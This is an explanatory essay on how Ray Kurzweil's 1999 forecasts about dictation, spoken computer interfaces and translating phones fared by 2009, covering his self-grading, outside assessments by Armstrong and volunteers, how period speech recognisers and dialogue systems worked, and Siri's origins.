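# Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 on speech recognition and language interfaces

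## What Kurzweil predicted, and how the predictions were graded

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author known for technology forecasts tied to specific dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Three of its predictions for 2009 concern speech: people would create most text by dictating to software, they would deal with computers by talking to them, and telephones would translate calls so that each speaker heard the other in his or her own language.

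Kurzweil wrote the chapter "2009" in the present tense, as a report from that year. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie picked out a passage that begins "It is now 2009. Individuals primarily use portable computers". This form is lively to read but hard to grade when a prediction lacks details that can be checked, such as a number and a date. For example, the chapter also says "Cables are disappearing", and a grader has to decide how many cables that means and whose they are.

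Kurzweil, who expected most text to come from dictation, worked in speech recognition himself. In 1982 he founded Kurzweil Applied Intelligence to build a word processor that people could operate by voice. He sold the firm to Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech technology company, in 1997. An alliance with Microsoft followed, and he thought it likely that Microsoft would use the technology in future products. Kurzweil (1999) says that personal computers became fast enough for fully continuous speech only while he was writing the book, and that he dictated the rest of it with his former firm's new program, Voice Xpress Plus, at around a hundred words a minute. He still called Voice Xpress "our latest product".

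Kurzweil still had an interest in the outcome after the sale. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) goes through his forecasts one at a time, and much of its evidence on speech consists of Dragon programs from Nuance Communications, which he identified as the former Kurzweil Computer Products, his first major firm. He wrote that Dragon NaturallySpeaking combined technology from Dragon Systems and Kurzweil Applied Intelligence. On translation, he mentioned a prototype that he had been demonstrating himself since 2008, and on devices for the blind, he cited a reader from another of his companies. The products were real, and he also listed other firms' products, but he was grading his own forecasts partly on products from businesses he had founded.

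Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the capacity and price-performance of information technologies improve exponentially, on a path smooth enough to project. He excludes some things from the law, such as which company or technical standard will win. The speech forecasts assume that computers would become fast enough to recognise speech well and that people would then prefer speaking to typing, but the law covers only computer speed.

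### The twelve passages

Speech comes up under seven of the ten headings into which Kurzweil later sorted the chapter. Twelve passages matter here.

| Subject | What the passage describes | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The majority of text comes from continuous speech recognition, which is far more accurate than human transcriptionists; keyboards survive | The Computer Itself |
| Text | Students work with computers "primarily by voice" and with a pointer that looks like a pencil | Education |
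| Text | In education too, "most textual language is created by speaking" | Education |
| Text | Writers use voice-activated word processing | The Arts |
| Text | Deaf people "commonly use" portable listening machines that display a live transcript | Disabilities |
| Talking to machines | Language user interfaces are "ubiquitous", and precise in routine business; many have an animated face | The Computer Itself |
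| Talking to machines | Intelligent assistants take spoken requests | Business and Economics |
| Talking to machines | Blind people talk with the device that reads to them and guides them | Disabilities |
| Talking to machines | Doctors consult computer systems by voice | Health & Medicine |
| Talking to machines | "Synthetic voices sound fully human" | Education |
| Translation | Translating telephones are "commonly used for many language pairs" and a "routine capability" of a personal computer | Communication |
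| Translation | Listening machines translate speech in real time, so hearing people commonly use them as well | Disabilities |

"Language user interface" is Kurzweil's term for an interface that combines speech recognition with some understanding of what the speaker said. "Translating telephone" is also his term.

The grade for each prediction depends on one or two words. "Majority" is the strictest because it requires more than half. If people speak 40 per cent of their text and type the rest, the claim fails, however good the software is. "Primarily" and "most" work the same way. "Ubiquitous" is looser, since it can mean that everybody has the thing or only that people encounter it everywhere. "Commonly used" and "routine" are looser still, and a grader has to decide whether to judge them by what many people do in an ordinary week or by what a buyer could find in a shop. The prediction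 about blind people includes no quantity, only what a blind person *can* do, so one working product on the market might satisfy it.

Kurzweil has used these differences in wording to defend his predictions. He wrote that he had not claimed eyeglass displays that project images onto the eye would be the majority, "or even common". That is a fair reading of his forecast, but it also means that the predictions in which he did write "majority" should be held to that word.

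### How a recogniser of the period worked

Continuous speech recognition software turns speech into text without requiring pauses between words. Earlier dictation programs required a short silence after each word, which marked where the word ended. Without those silences, the program has to identify the words and their boundaries together, which greatly increases the number of possibilities. This is one reason the technology was, in Kurzweil's phrase, "hungry for MIPs", meaning processor speed.

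Most commercial speech recognisers between 1999 and 2009 shared one design. The program cut the sound into short overlapping slices, about a hundred a second, and reduced each slice to a few dozen numbers that describe how its energy is spread across low and high frequencies. These numbers, called features, preserve most of what separates an "s" from an "ee" and discard much that does not matter for transcribing the words, such as the exact pitch of the voice.

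An acoustic model then estimated how likely these features were if the speaker had said a given word. The usual tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats each speech sound as a short chain of states, commonly three, for its beginning, middle and end. With every new slice, the chain either stays in its current state or moves to the next, each with a certain probability, and each state has its own statistical pattern of features. The states are "hidden" because the program observes only the features and must infer the states from them. Because a state can repeat for many slices or few, the same chain fits both long and short versions of a vowel. Developers estimated the probabilities from many hours of transcribed recordings, and a dictation program typically adjusted them to its owner's voice.

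Sound alone is not enough to identify every word. "I need two tickets" and "I need to tickets" sound alike, so no acoustic model can distinguish them. The recogniser therefore also used a language model, a table of how likely each word is to follow the one or two words before it. Developers compiled this table by counting word sequences in a large body of text. "Need two tickets" appears far more often than "need to tickets", so the recogniser wrote "two".

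The last step was a search for the sentence that did best on both counts. Write X for the features and W for a candidate sentence. The program wants the W that is most probable given X, and by Bayes' rule this is the W that maximises

P(X | W) × P(W),

where the acoustic model gives the first factor and the language model the second. Trying every sentence is out of the question. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words. The program therefore built its candidates from left to right and dropped those whose score fell too far behind the leader's. A faster computer could afford to keep more candidates alive, and so lost the right sentence less often. Meaning played no part in any of this. A system that was to act on a request, and not merely write it down, needed further software.

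The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate. A tester lines up the output with the words actually spoken and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), choosing the alignment that needs the fewest corrections. With N for the number of words spoken,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose someone says "please send the report to Anna before noon", which is eight words, and the program writes "please send report to Anna be for noon". It has deleted "the", substituted "be" for "before", and inserted "for". That makes three errors in eight words, a rate of 37.5 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because insertions count as errors. All words count equally, so missing "the" is as serious an error as missing "not". Even at a rate of 5 per cent, a person dictating at Kurzweil's hundred words a minute has five mistakes to find and correct for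 each minute of speech.

To check the prediction that software would be more accurate than human transcriptionists, a tester can give both the same recordings and compare their word error rates. Checking the prediction that the majority of text would be spoken would instead require counting how much text people speak and how much they type.

### Kurzweil's own count

*Disappointment in the Future* (2009), a blog post, went through a list of the forecasts from an internet forum and said that it was "not looking good". In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who ran the website Accelerating Future, suggested that seven of the forecasts were wrong. Kurzweil replied that these seven were an unfair selection from his 108 predictions. According to IEEE Spectrum, he judged 89 of the 108 entirely correct, 13 "essentially correct", 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. By his count, then,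 102 predictions, or 94.4 per cent, were entirely or essentially correct.

The full analysis, dated October 2010, has different numbers. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions: 115 correct (78 per cent), 12 essentially correct (8 per cent), 17 partially correct (12 per cent) and 3 wrong (2 per cent). Correct and essentially correct predictions together came to 127, or 86 per cent. The total was 39 higher than in the earlier count, and the number of partially correct predictions had risen from 3 to 17. Kurzweil had changed what he counted as one prediction, and perhaps some of his judgments too.

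Kurzweil graded a prediction "partially correct" if only some parts of it held in 2009. He graded it "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or a few years. He defends the second grade by saying that the book specified its predictions by decade, not by single year. He illustrates this with his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test, a test of whether it can pass for human in conversation, by 2029. Kurzweil concedes that if a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money. But he argues that his own picture of the future would still be the better one, because Kapor thought the achievement was much further off, if it was possible at all.

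That argument is decent for 2029 but much weaker for 2009. Dictation software was already on sale in 1999, and few people held that it would never improve or would need another century. Most of the information in a ten-year forecast about an existing product is in the timing. Kurzweil explains in the same document that he took up forecasting because inventions usually fail through bad timing. An entrepreneur who planned for a 2009 market that arrived in 2012 would have made the mistake the forecasts were meant to prevent.

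### Outside graders

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, did his own check in 2012. He counted 63 paragraphs of prediction in the chapter, drew ten at random, and graded each by its wording, with no credit for near misses. He was lenient on dates, accepting anything that had come true by the end of 2011, because Kurzweil seemed to have squeezed many forecasts into the frame of "ten years from 1999". He graded five of the ten as true to some extent and four as false to some extent, and could not classify one.

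Ten paragraphs is a small sample, so Armstrong calculated a probability distribution for the share of all the paragraphs that are true. He started by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then updated on the ten grades, counting the unclassifiable one as equally likely to be true or false. The expected share was about 54 per cent. Kurzweil's figure of 86 per cent lies at the 99th percentile of the distribution, so on these grades there is only about a 1 per cent chance that the true share is that high. When Armstrong changed the two most arguable grades in Kurzweil's favour, 86 per cent was still at the 94th percentile.

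These were still one man's judgments, so Armstrong broke the chapter into 172 separate statements and asked for volunteers on the forum Less Wrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them returned assessments. Each worked through the statements in a random order and rated them on a five-point scale. Armstrong told them to give the predictions until 2011 to come true, to assume they were about the United States, and to give no benefit of the doubt to vague wording. He also told them to consider whether a person in 1999 could have used each statement to plan ahead. True statements were to be rated true even if they were obvious.

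The nine volunteers produced 531 assessments. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that 27 per cent were true, 15 per cent weakly true, 14 per cent weakly false, 32 per cent false, and 11 per cent impossible to decide. In total, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. One volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements, supplying nearly a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia graded more harshly. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports 30 per cent true or weakly true from that group and 57 per cent false or weakly false. These figures are less reliable than those from the nine volunteers because the Youtopia group chose which statements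 to grade.

The nine graders were also imperfect judges, since they knew whose forecasts they were grading and most of them read the same forum. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* offered several reasons why such people might give low grades, including that they may not have heard of the newest products and that strangers read a vague sentence less generously than its author does. One commenter thought Kurzweil's vocabulary explained part of the gap, since he seemed to call a thing "common" once it was commercially available, whatever its price or sales.

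Totals also depend on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil counts the five-sentence passage on language user interfaces as one prediction, while Armstrong's list has a separate entry for the sentence about animated personalities. Elsewhere Kurzweil divides the text more finely. He counts the sentence about the translating telephone as one prediction and its closing clause, that the personal computer also serves as a phone, as another. If four linked claims all fail because the first does, counting them separately records four misses instead of one. Splitting a sentence can also add an easy hit. The chapter predicts that intelligent roads will be in use for long-distance travel while local roads remain conventional. One of the nine graders marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, and wondered why the easy half should earn a point.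 The claim that most text comes from speech appears in the chapter twice, under computers and under education, so it is counted twice in every total.

For these reasons, neither 86 nor 42 per cent is strictly a measurement. Still, the gap is hard to explain only by differences in how the predictions were split up and how generously they were graded, since the volunteers allowed two extra years. Armstrong and colleagues called 42 per cent impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific, though they admitted that it is very hard to judge in hindsight how difficult a prediction was. They criticized Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested to them that he "does not make good use of feedback", and advised readers to trust his model of exponential progress in computing more than his personal judgment.

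### The argument over wording

Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, argued in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal and that most of his other forecasts had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". His main example was Kurzweil's prediction, in a 2005 talk, that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that small devices would take over the work of computers, it was already coming true in 2005, since smartphones and pocket computers had been on sale for years. Rennie also found it odd that Kurzweil accused his critics of "myopic" readings but defended himself with such "lawyerly" ones.

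Kurzweil objected to the article, especially to the word "foolproof". On 30 December 2010 the magazine admitted that an editor had inserted the word after Rennie last saw the text. Kurzweil's complaint was fair, but it did not answer the article's criticism. He gives a better answer in his own analysis, where he argues that critics pick out the few failures, ignore the many successes, and apply today's product categories to sentences from the 1990s. He argues that a phone is a personal computer in every sense that mattered in 1999.

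Kurzweil is right about the phone, but the same document supports Rennie's point about method. Kurzweil marks as correct the forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" because people carry devices in shirt pockets and on belt loops, which is a very loose reading of "embedded". He reads the prediction about eyeglass displays strictly literally. In both cases he chooses the reading that makes the prediction correct. He does not do this every time, and he marks himself down on dictation, where the word "majority" left little room for interpretation.

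Alex Knapp reviewed the 2009 forecasts for Forbes and found most of them wrong. He was especially scornful of the forecast of continued economic expansion, which he called "Wrong in every way." A technology bubble had burst near the start of the decade, and a financial collapse had come near its end. Kurzweil sent a rebuttal in March 2012, which Knapp published. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal whose blog follows futurists critically, granted that the rebuttal made a few good points, but noted that Kurzweil had cited a detailed report on the high accuracy of his predictions without mentioning that he had written it.

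The 86 per cent figure has been repeated more often than the qualifications that came with it. In an interview with Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that 86 per cent of the 147 predictions "were correct" and that 78 per cent were right "exactly to the year".

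## Most text would be dictated

Kurzweil's main forecast about text in 2009 had two parts. People would dictate more than half of all text to speech recognition software, and the software would make far fewer mistakes than the human transcriptionists it had recently replaced. Either part could be true without the other. Software could outperform professional transcriptionists while nearly everyone kept typing, which is close to what happened in the years after 2009.

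### Earlier forecasts

Kurzweil had been too early about dictation before. Time's *Can we talk?* (1986) reported that his planned VoiceWriter would probably sell for $24,000, and that industry experts expected sales of speech-recognition machines to grow from under $100 million that year to $2 billion by 1990. In an imagined look back at the 1990s, Kurzweil wrote that people started creating text on voice-activated word processors early in that decade. His firm did release such a product, Kurzweil VOICE for Windows, with a vocabulary of about 200,000 words. But according to the trade journal Pen-Based Computing, the first release needed its own sound board and relied on discrete speech, so users had to pause between words.

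Bill Gates was similarly optimistic. In a 1995 forecast collected by Elon University, he wrote that within ten years a computer would be able to decipher an arbitrary spoken sentence. Kurzweil's prediction went further, because it also required most people to prefer dictation to a keyboard.

### Dictation in 2009

The leading dictation program of the time was Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Kurzweil cites a figure of 99.5 per cent accuracy for version 9, from a 2006 New York Times column by the technology writer David Pogue. He says he got the same result with version 10 after training it on his voice for ten minutes. That is one wrong word in 200, or one every two minutes at a hundred words a minute. In 2010, Pogue reported in *Talk to the Machine* that he got 99.9 per cent in his own test without any training.

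These results come from two enthusiasts, each speaking carefully into a microphone. Pogue said that dictation required no background noise, preferably no accent, and every comma and full stop spoken aloud. Readers often asked him whether the software could transcribe their phone calls and interviews, and he told them it could not.

Dictation software had made the most progress in medicine. Doctors produce many notes, and a specialised vocabulary makes speech easier to recognise by narrowing the likely words. Nuance, which owned Dragon, sold hospitals a system with 25 languages and 150 specialised vocabularies. Physics Today's *Computers make strides in recognizing speech* (2010), summarising a New York Times survey, reported that software could handle routine conversations at doctors' offices.

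Dictation reached phones last. They had been too weak to run a large-vocabulary recogniser, so Nuance's Dragon Dictation app sent the recording to the company's servers, which returned the text within seconds. The app came out for the iPhone in December 2009, the last month of the forecast period, and users had downloaded more than 3.5 million copies by July 2010. Kurzweil also mentions Google Voice, which turned voicemail into text, but those callers did not intend to write anything.

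All this dictation was far from producing a majority of text. Kurzweil's own document puts the number of emails sent in 2009 at 90 trillion. If nine in ten were automated junk and the rest averaged 50 words, people wrote 450 trillion words of email. If ten million people each dictated a thousand words every day of the year, which is a generous assumption, they produced 3.65 trillion words, less than 1 per cent of the email alone. These assumptions are rough, but dictation would have to be about 60 times larger to make up half of the email total.

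### Software against human transcribers

The accuracy claim looks better, with a figure of 99.5 per cent, but speech recognition software did much worse on conversation. In the widely discussed blog post *Rest in Peas*, Fortner (2010) used years of benchmark tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to argue that accuracy on conversational speech had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80 per cent, while people reached as much as 98 per cent.

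The two sets of figures are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone dictating knows they are speaking to a machine, uses whole phrases and learns which habits cause errors. People in a recorded telephone conversation are talking to each other. They hesitate, interrupt, slur words and abandon sentences, and the recogniser has usually not processed either voice before.

Dragon's 99.5 per cent and the human 98 per cent do not show that the software was ahead, because Dragon's figure is for easy speech and the human figure is for hard speech. On conversation, the software did much worse than people. Kurzweil cites no test of the two on the same recordings of careful dictation. His discussion of the prediction covers phones and apps but does not return to the transcriptionists.

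Fortner went further and argued that the whole approach had reached its limit. He wrote that the core methods dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and that progress since then had come mainly from faster computers and more digital text. The text available for language models had grown from about a million words in the 1980s to a trillion in 2006, but after 2001 neither more data nor more computing power helped. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and found no change.

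Fortner explained that a recogniser favours the most common phrase that fits the sound. "Serve as the inspiration" is ten times more likely than "serve as the installation", so a speaker who means "installation" is more likely to be transcribed wrongly. The rare word often carries the meaning. He concluded that a machine would have to understand language before it could transcribe it reliably, whereas pioneers had hoped that speech recognition would lead to understanding.

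If Fortner was right, faster computers would not produce better recognisers, which would undermine Kurzweil's method. The economist Arnold Kling drew that conclusion on Econlib (2010), citing Fortner's post as evidence that raw computer power cannot solve complex problems.

The replies found real weaknesses in Fortner's argument. One of Kling's readers pointed out that Fortner's curve for Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, ended in 2002. That was only a year after the supposed plateau, so the curve was weak evidence about the rest of the decade. Another conversational series ran to 2004 and was still improving. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He objected that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined task, and that companies could tune recognisers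 in use to accuracy in the high 90s on narrow tasks. He also disputed the claim that funding had dried up, saying that the Pentagon's research agency had moved money from dialogue systems to a large project on interpreting speech and text in many languages. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn’t Dead* argued that the stalled accuracy Fortner described did not mean the technology was dead.

None of these replies showed that speech recognition was as accurate as human listeners. Fortner's evidence was enough to show that the accuracy claim was false for conversation in 2009, but not that software would remain less accurate than people.

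### Why accurate software lost to the keyboard

Speaking is much faster than typing, so dictation seems bound to win once the software is good. Corrections complicate this. Let s be the speaking speed and t the typing speed, both in words a minute. Let c be the number of seconds needed to correct one error, and e the number of errors in 100 words. Dictating and correcting 100 words takes 6000/s + c × e seconds, and typing them takes 6000/t. Dictation is therefore faster when

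e < (6000/t − 6000/s) / c.

If a speaker dictates at 100 words a minute and each correction takes 10 seconds, a 100-word passage takes 60 seconds plus 10 for each correction. Typing it takes 150 seconds at 40 words a minute and 100 seconds at 60.

| Errors in 100 words | Dictating and correcting | Against the 40-word typist | Against the 60-word typist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 seconds | faster | faster |
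| 4 | 100 seconds | faster | equal |
| 9 | 150 seconds | equal | slower |
| 20 | 260 seconds | slower | slower |

Dictation therefore beats the 40-word typist below 9 errors and the 60-word typist below 4.

Ten seconds is also optimistic when a correction goes wrong. *Speech error correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) reports that 32 per cent of corrections repair new problems caused by an earlier attempt. If so, only 68 corrections in 100 deal with the recogniser's original mistakes, and each of those mistakes takes about 1.5 corrections, or nearly 15 seconds. The limits then fall from 9 errors to about 6, and from 4 to fewer than 3. Larson and Mowatt also report that people usually try to fix a spoken error by speaking again, and turn to something more reliable, such as typing, when that fails.

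Even so, half an error per 100 words is well within all of these limits. By 2009, accuracy was no longer the main obstacle for a practised user with a good microphone.

The time spent composing reduced dictation's speed advantage even more. Kurzweil (1999) admitted that he did not write a hundred words every minute, because he changed his mind a lot. If 100 words need three minutes of thought by either method, dictation takes 245 seconds in all and typing at 40 words a minute takes 330. Dictation is then only about a third faster, rather than more than twice as fast. The difference is smaller still for people who have composed at a keyboard for years, because they also think while they type.

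Dictation also works poorly in shared rooms. Everyone nearby can hear the message, and an office full of people dictating is noisy. The calculation favored dictation most on phones, since someone who types 20 words a minute on a small screen could tolerate up to 24 errors, but people often use phones in public. The app raised another privacy problem because, according to Pogue, Nuance kept millions of users' speech samples to test its software, and nobody knew.

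People who did dictate usually had a strong reason. In an article in Speech Technology, Pieraccini cited physical disability and the need to produce thousands of words a day. Pogue called speech recognition "plan B" for most of its users.

### The grades

Kurzweil graded the main prediction "partially correct", conceding that dictation did not produce the majority of text. He graded nearly the same claim about students "wrong", one of only three such grades among the 147 predictions. The difference is hard to justify, because both passages also say that keyboards would survive, which might earn partial credit. The inconsistency did not affect his 86 per cent accuracy figure, which does not count partially correct predictions as correct.

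He also rated "partially correct" the forecast that students would work primarily by voice and with a pencil-like pointer. His reason was that voice apps were popular but "not yet universally used", which is a much smaller shortfall than students using voice only occasionally when the forecast said "primarily".

The forecast about deaf people received the same grade. Kurzweil said the technology existed but Nuance had not aimed it at deaf users. His assessment is too generous, because a listening machine has to transcribe other people, at a distance and in noisy rooms, and Pogue found that the software could not do this kind of work.

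Kurzweil marked "writers use voice-activated word processing" as correct, which is fair because the prediction doesn't specify a quantity. He added that this was not yet the case when he made the prediction, but he had dictated part of the book containing it.

Armstrong graded the main prediction false. He had no proper data on how much text people dictated, so he relied on everyday observation. For the accuracy claim, he cited NIST's assessment that software was far from surpassing human transcription.

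### Neural networks after 2009

Recognisers improved greatly in the following decade because developers began using deep neural networks. A neural network is a series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a deep network has many layers of these calculations. At first, developers used deep networks to replace only one part of the older design and kept the language model and the search unchanged. The network took in a slice of sound, along with the slices just before and after it, and estimated the probability of each hidden state. During training, a program compared these estimates with the right answers and adjusted each weight slightly to reduce the error.

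Later systems replaced the separate parts with a single network, called an end-to-end model, that turns sound into letters or pieces of words. Developers train it on recordings paired with transcripts and don't have to mark where each sound begins. In one common form, an encoder converts the recording into a series of numerical summaries, and a decoder produces the text piece by piece, giving most weight at each step to the relevant stretch of sound. Another form, the transducer, produces text as the sound arrives, which suits live transcription.

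In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Hannun (2021) credits the improvement to large transcribed data sets, faster graphics processors and better learning methods. By his account, error rates on two of the most studied benchmarks had fallen below those of professional transcribers several years before 2021. One was Switchboard, the source of Fortner's flat curve. More data and computing power did help once developers had models that could use them. That supports Kurzweil's faith in growing computer power, but his law did not predict when those models would arrive.

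The accuracy claim came true years late, and only on some recordings. Hannun warns against concluding more than this, because people still understood speech better than machines in most settings. The benchmarks use short utterances out of context, while a human listener draws on the topic, the earlier conversation and the speaker's face. Adapting a model to one person can greatly reduce errors. He cites a 64 per cent cut in error rates for users with speech disorders, which would turn 25 errors in 100 words into 9.

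Live captions of speech are now a common feature of phones, so the listening machine Kurzweil predicted for deaf people has arrived, though after 2009. Errors matter more in captions than in dictation, because a deaf reader may be unable to tell that a word is wrong. Hannun expected software to do 99 per cent of transcription work, including captioning, by 2030, while people checked the results and transcribed the difficult recordings.

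### Ten years more

In 2010 Kurzweil wrote that his prediction of mostly dictated text would probably still be false in several years but "may plausibly become the case within ten years". Two months later, Pogue wrote that the keyboard would not disappear "in our lifetime".

By 2020 several of the old obstacles had shrunk. Google had shown a recogniser that ran on the phone and was nearly as accurate as one on a server, so dictation no longer required a connection or sending the recording to a company. Yet Hannun's review of the decade describes the spread of voice assistants and smart speakers, not a move from typing to dictation. It gives no figure for the share of text that people dictate, and Kurzweil gave none in 2010. Without a count of spoken and typed words, the ten-year remark has not been shown to be correct, for 2020 or since.

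The share of text that is dictated has also become harder to define. Kurzweil assumed that a person would supply every word, by voice or by hand. Clinical software can now draft a doctor's note from a conversation with a patient, even though the doctor wasn't dictating. A language model can turn one typed sentence into a page, most of which nobody typed or dictated.

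## People would deal with computers by talking to them

Kurzweil's second prediction was about software that acts on what a person says, rather than only writing it down as dictation software does. He expected people in 2009 to buy things, make reservations and look up information through language user interfaces.

Two passages of the book make five claims that a grader can check separately. Kurzweil predicted that language user interfaces would be ubiquitous in 2009. They would be "quite responsive and precise" on routine business. Each would handle only certain types of task. They would frequently have an animated personality, so that making a reservation would resemble a video call with a simulated person. Finally, intelligent assistants, which add problem solving, would "have become a primary interface" to information services.

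Kurzweil's prediction that language interfaces would be precise is easier to meet because he also predicted they would be narrow. A system that only sells train tickets can become precise long before one that has to answer any question.

### How a telephone system took a booking

Suppose someone calls a railway in 2009 to book a seat from Boston to New York on Friday. The line probably uses directed dialogue, in which the caller answers set questions and the system accepts only answers from a prepared list. The first question is "Which city are you leaving from?"

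A developer has already written a grammar for that question, which defines every answer the recogniser can return. The grammar might allow four openings (nothing at all, "from", "I'm leaving from" and "I want to leave from"), 500 station names, and an optional "please". That makes 4 × 500 × 2 = 4,000 possible answers. Choosing among them is far easier than dictation, so the recogniser can work with a stranger's voice on a poor line.

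The recogniser returns the allowed answer that best fits the sound and a score for the fit. The grammar also gives each answer a meaning, so "Boston" and "I'm leaving from Boston, please" both produce the value BOSTON. The system stores this in a field called "origin", then asks for the destination and the date. If the score is poor, it repeats the question, and if the score is middling, it asks "Did you say Boston?" Once the fields are full, it reads the booking back and waits for a yes. It then uses the fields to search the railway's database for Friday trains with free seats and reads out the result.

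The confirmation questions make such a system much more accurate. Suppose a booking has five fields and the recogniser gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five are then right in 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, of calls. If the system catches every mistake by asking, and a second attempt is also right 95 per cent of the time, each field ends up right 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole booking nearly 99 per cent. The caller has to answer up to five extra questions.

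Directed dialogue fails when the caller says something the developer did not foresee. "The same as last week" is not in the grammar, so the recogniser either rejects it or picks the station name that sounds closest. Even for a yes-or-no question, the developer must anticipate answers like "you bet" and "no way".

Some companies let callers phrase the request themselves, with an opening such as AT&T's "How may I help you?" Nobody can list all the possible answers to that question, so developers collected thousands of recorded replies and had people transcribe them and label each with its meaning. They used the transcripts to build a statistical language model like the one in a dictation program, and the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts any sentence into one of a fixed set of requests. A caller who said "I got charged twice" could then reach the billing department even though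 no developer had written that sentence down. But companies didn't have these recordings when they first built a system, and labelling them was slow, so handwritten grammars remained the norm.

Understanding spontaneous requests was still a research problem. A three-year European project called LUNA, which finished around the end of 2009, produced prototypes for a French tourism service, an Italian help desk and a Polish public transport planner.

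### What people could talk to in 2009

Automated company phone lines were the most familiar example. The technology was by then cheap enough that a small business could rent a recogniser for its line for $7.99 a month, with a vocabulary of up to 500 words at a time. Google ran a free spoken directory service, GOOG-411, and both Google and Microsoft accepted spoken searches on smartphones. In a 2009 survey by the market research company J.D. Power, about 60 per cent of car owners with factory-installed navigation systems said that theirs had speech recognition.

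Kurzweil gave most weight to newer products. One was Vlingo, a phone app that sent messages, searched the web and updated Facebook by voice. The user pressed a button and began with a command such as "email to", followed by the details. Vlingo claimed about four million users worldwide, who had used it more than 100 million times, or about 25 times each. Even if all of them had been American, they would have made up little more than 1 per cent of the country's population. Unlike the railway's phone line, the app did not ask questions to fill in missing details.

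Voice Control on the iPhone 3GS, which Apple introduced in 2009, did less. It made phone calls and played music.

Kurzweil's example of an animated personality was his own character, Ramona, then in version 4.0 on his website. Ramona had a moving face and some ability to process language, but users needed a separate speech program such as Dragon to talk to her. He added that businesses used some such characters for simple transactions, but he did not name any. He gave no completion rates for any spoken system, so his evidence does not show whether the claim about precision was correct.

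### Siri

Siri, the product closest to the forecast, came out five weeks after 2009 ended. It began as military research at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. According to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010), the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked SRI in the early 2000s to study whether a "personalized assistant that learns" was feasible. DARPA awarded SRI $22 million in 2003, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* recounts that the project became one of the largest in the field, with a budget of $150 million over five years and more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. The researchers wanted software that could reason, learn from experience, explain its actions and cope with surprises.

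SRI set up a separate company, Siri, Inc., to bring the work to consumers. SRI's *Siri* dates this to 2007, and Xconomy to 2008. The company raised $24 million in two rounds, including $15.5 million in November 2009. Xconomy describes the iPhone 3GS as a lucky break for Siri. Apple's App Store, which opened in 2008, gave the company a way to reach users. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns could have projected the phone's speed, but none of the other developments.

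The public first heard of Siri in 2009, the forecast year. In a keynote on 16 June, Tom Gruber, one of the company's founders, demonstrated a working version to a technical audience (Gruber, 2009, *Siri*). He called it a virtual personal assistant that would converse in ordinary language, act on its owner's behalf and improve with use. According to a personal blog post from the same month, *siri virtual personal assistant iphone* (2009), the app would be available to download "later this summer". A blog is weak evidence of a company's plans, but if the date was right, an ordinary product delay kept Siri from being released in 2009.

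The free app appeared on 4 February 2010, at first only for the iPhone 3GS. It reserved restaurant tables, booked concert tickets and looked up the weather on spoken command. Its main advance over the railway line was in the order of the conversation. A user could say "a table for two near here at eight", giving the number of people, the place and the time at once, and the assistant needed to ask only about what was missing or unclear. The app still had to fill in fields and query services, and it could act only through the services it was connected to.

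MIT Technology Review's *Apple Expected to Acquire Siri* (2010) concluded from its writer's tests that the app had lived up to the hype. News of Apple's purchase came on 28 April, less than three months after the app's release, and the article expressed regret that an Android version was now unlikely. Apple built Siri into the iPhone 4S in October 2011.

### The grades

Kurzweil graded both the interface and assistant predictions "partially correct". He conceded that language user interfaces were not yet ubiquitous and "probably won't be over the next few years", so the interface prediction did not qualify for his grade of "essentially correct" either. On assistants, he argued that all the elements existed but no single product fully combined them, although Siri came close.

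That defence is weak, because separate elements existed in 1999 too. Kurzweil was dictating to a continuous speech program by then, and Microsoft had put an animated paperclip into its Office software in 1997. The forecast was about combining the elements and about everyday use. He also doesn't discuss the claim that assistants had become a primary interface, which was plainly false in 2009, or the passage's colourful details. He had described a poll in which users preferred female personalities, and named the two favourites as Maggie, supposedly a waitress in a Harvard Square café, and Michelle, a stripper from New Orleans.

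Armstrong graded the interface prediction "weakly true", largely because of Siri. He thought the passage described Siri almost perfectly, apart from the visible character, and he read "ubiquitous" loosely to mean "found everywhere". His grade depended on counting events up to the end of 2011, when the iPhone 4S had been on sale for less than three months. Even the original Siri app would have missed a cutoff at the end of 2009.

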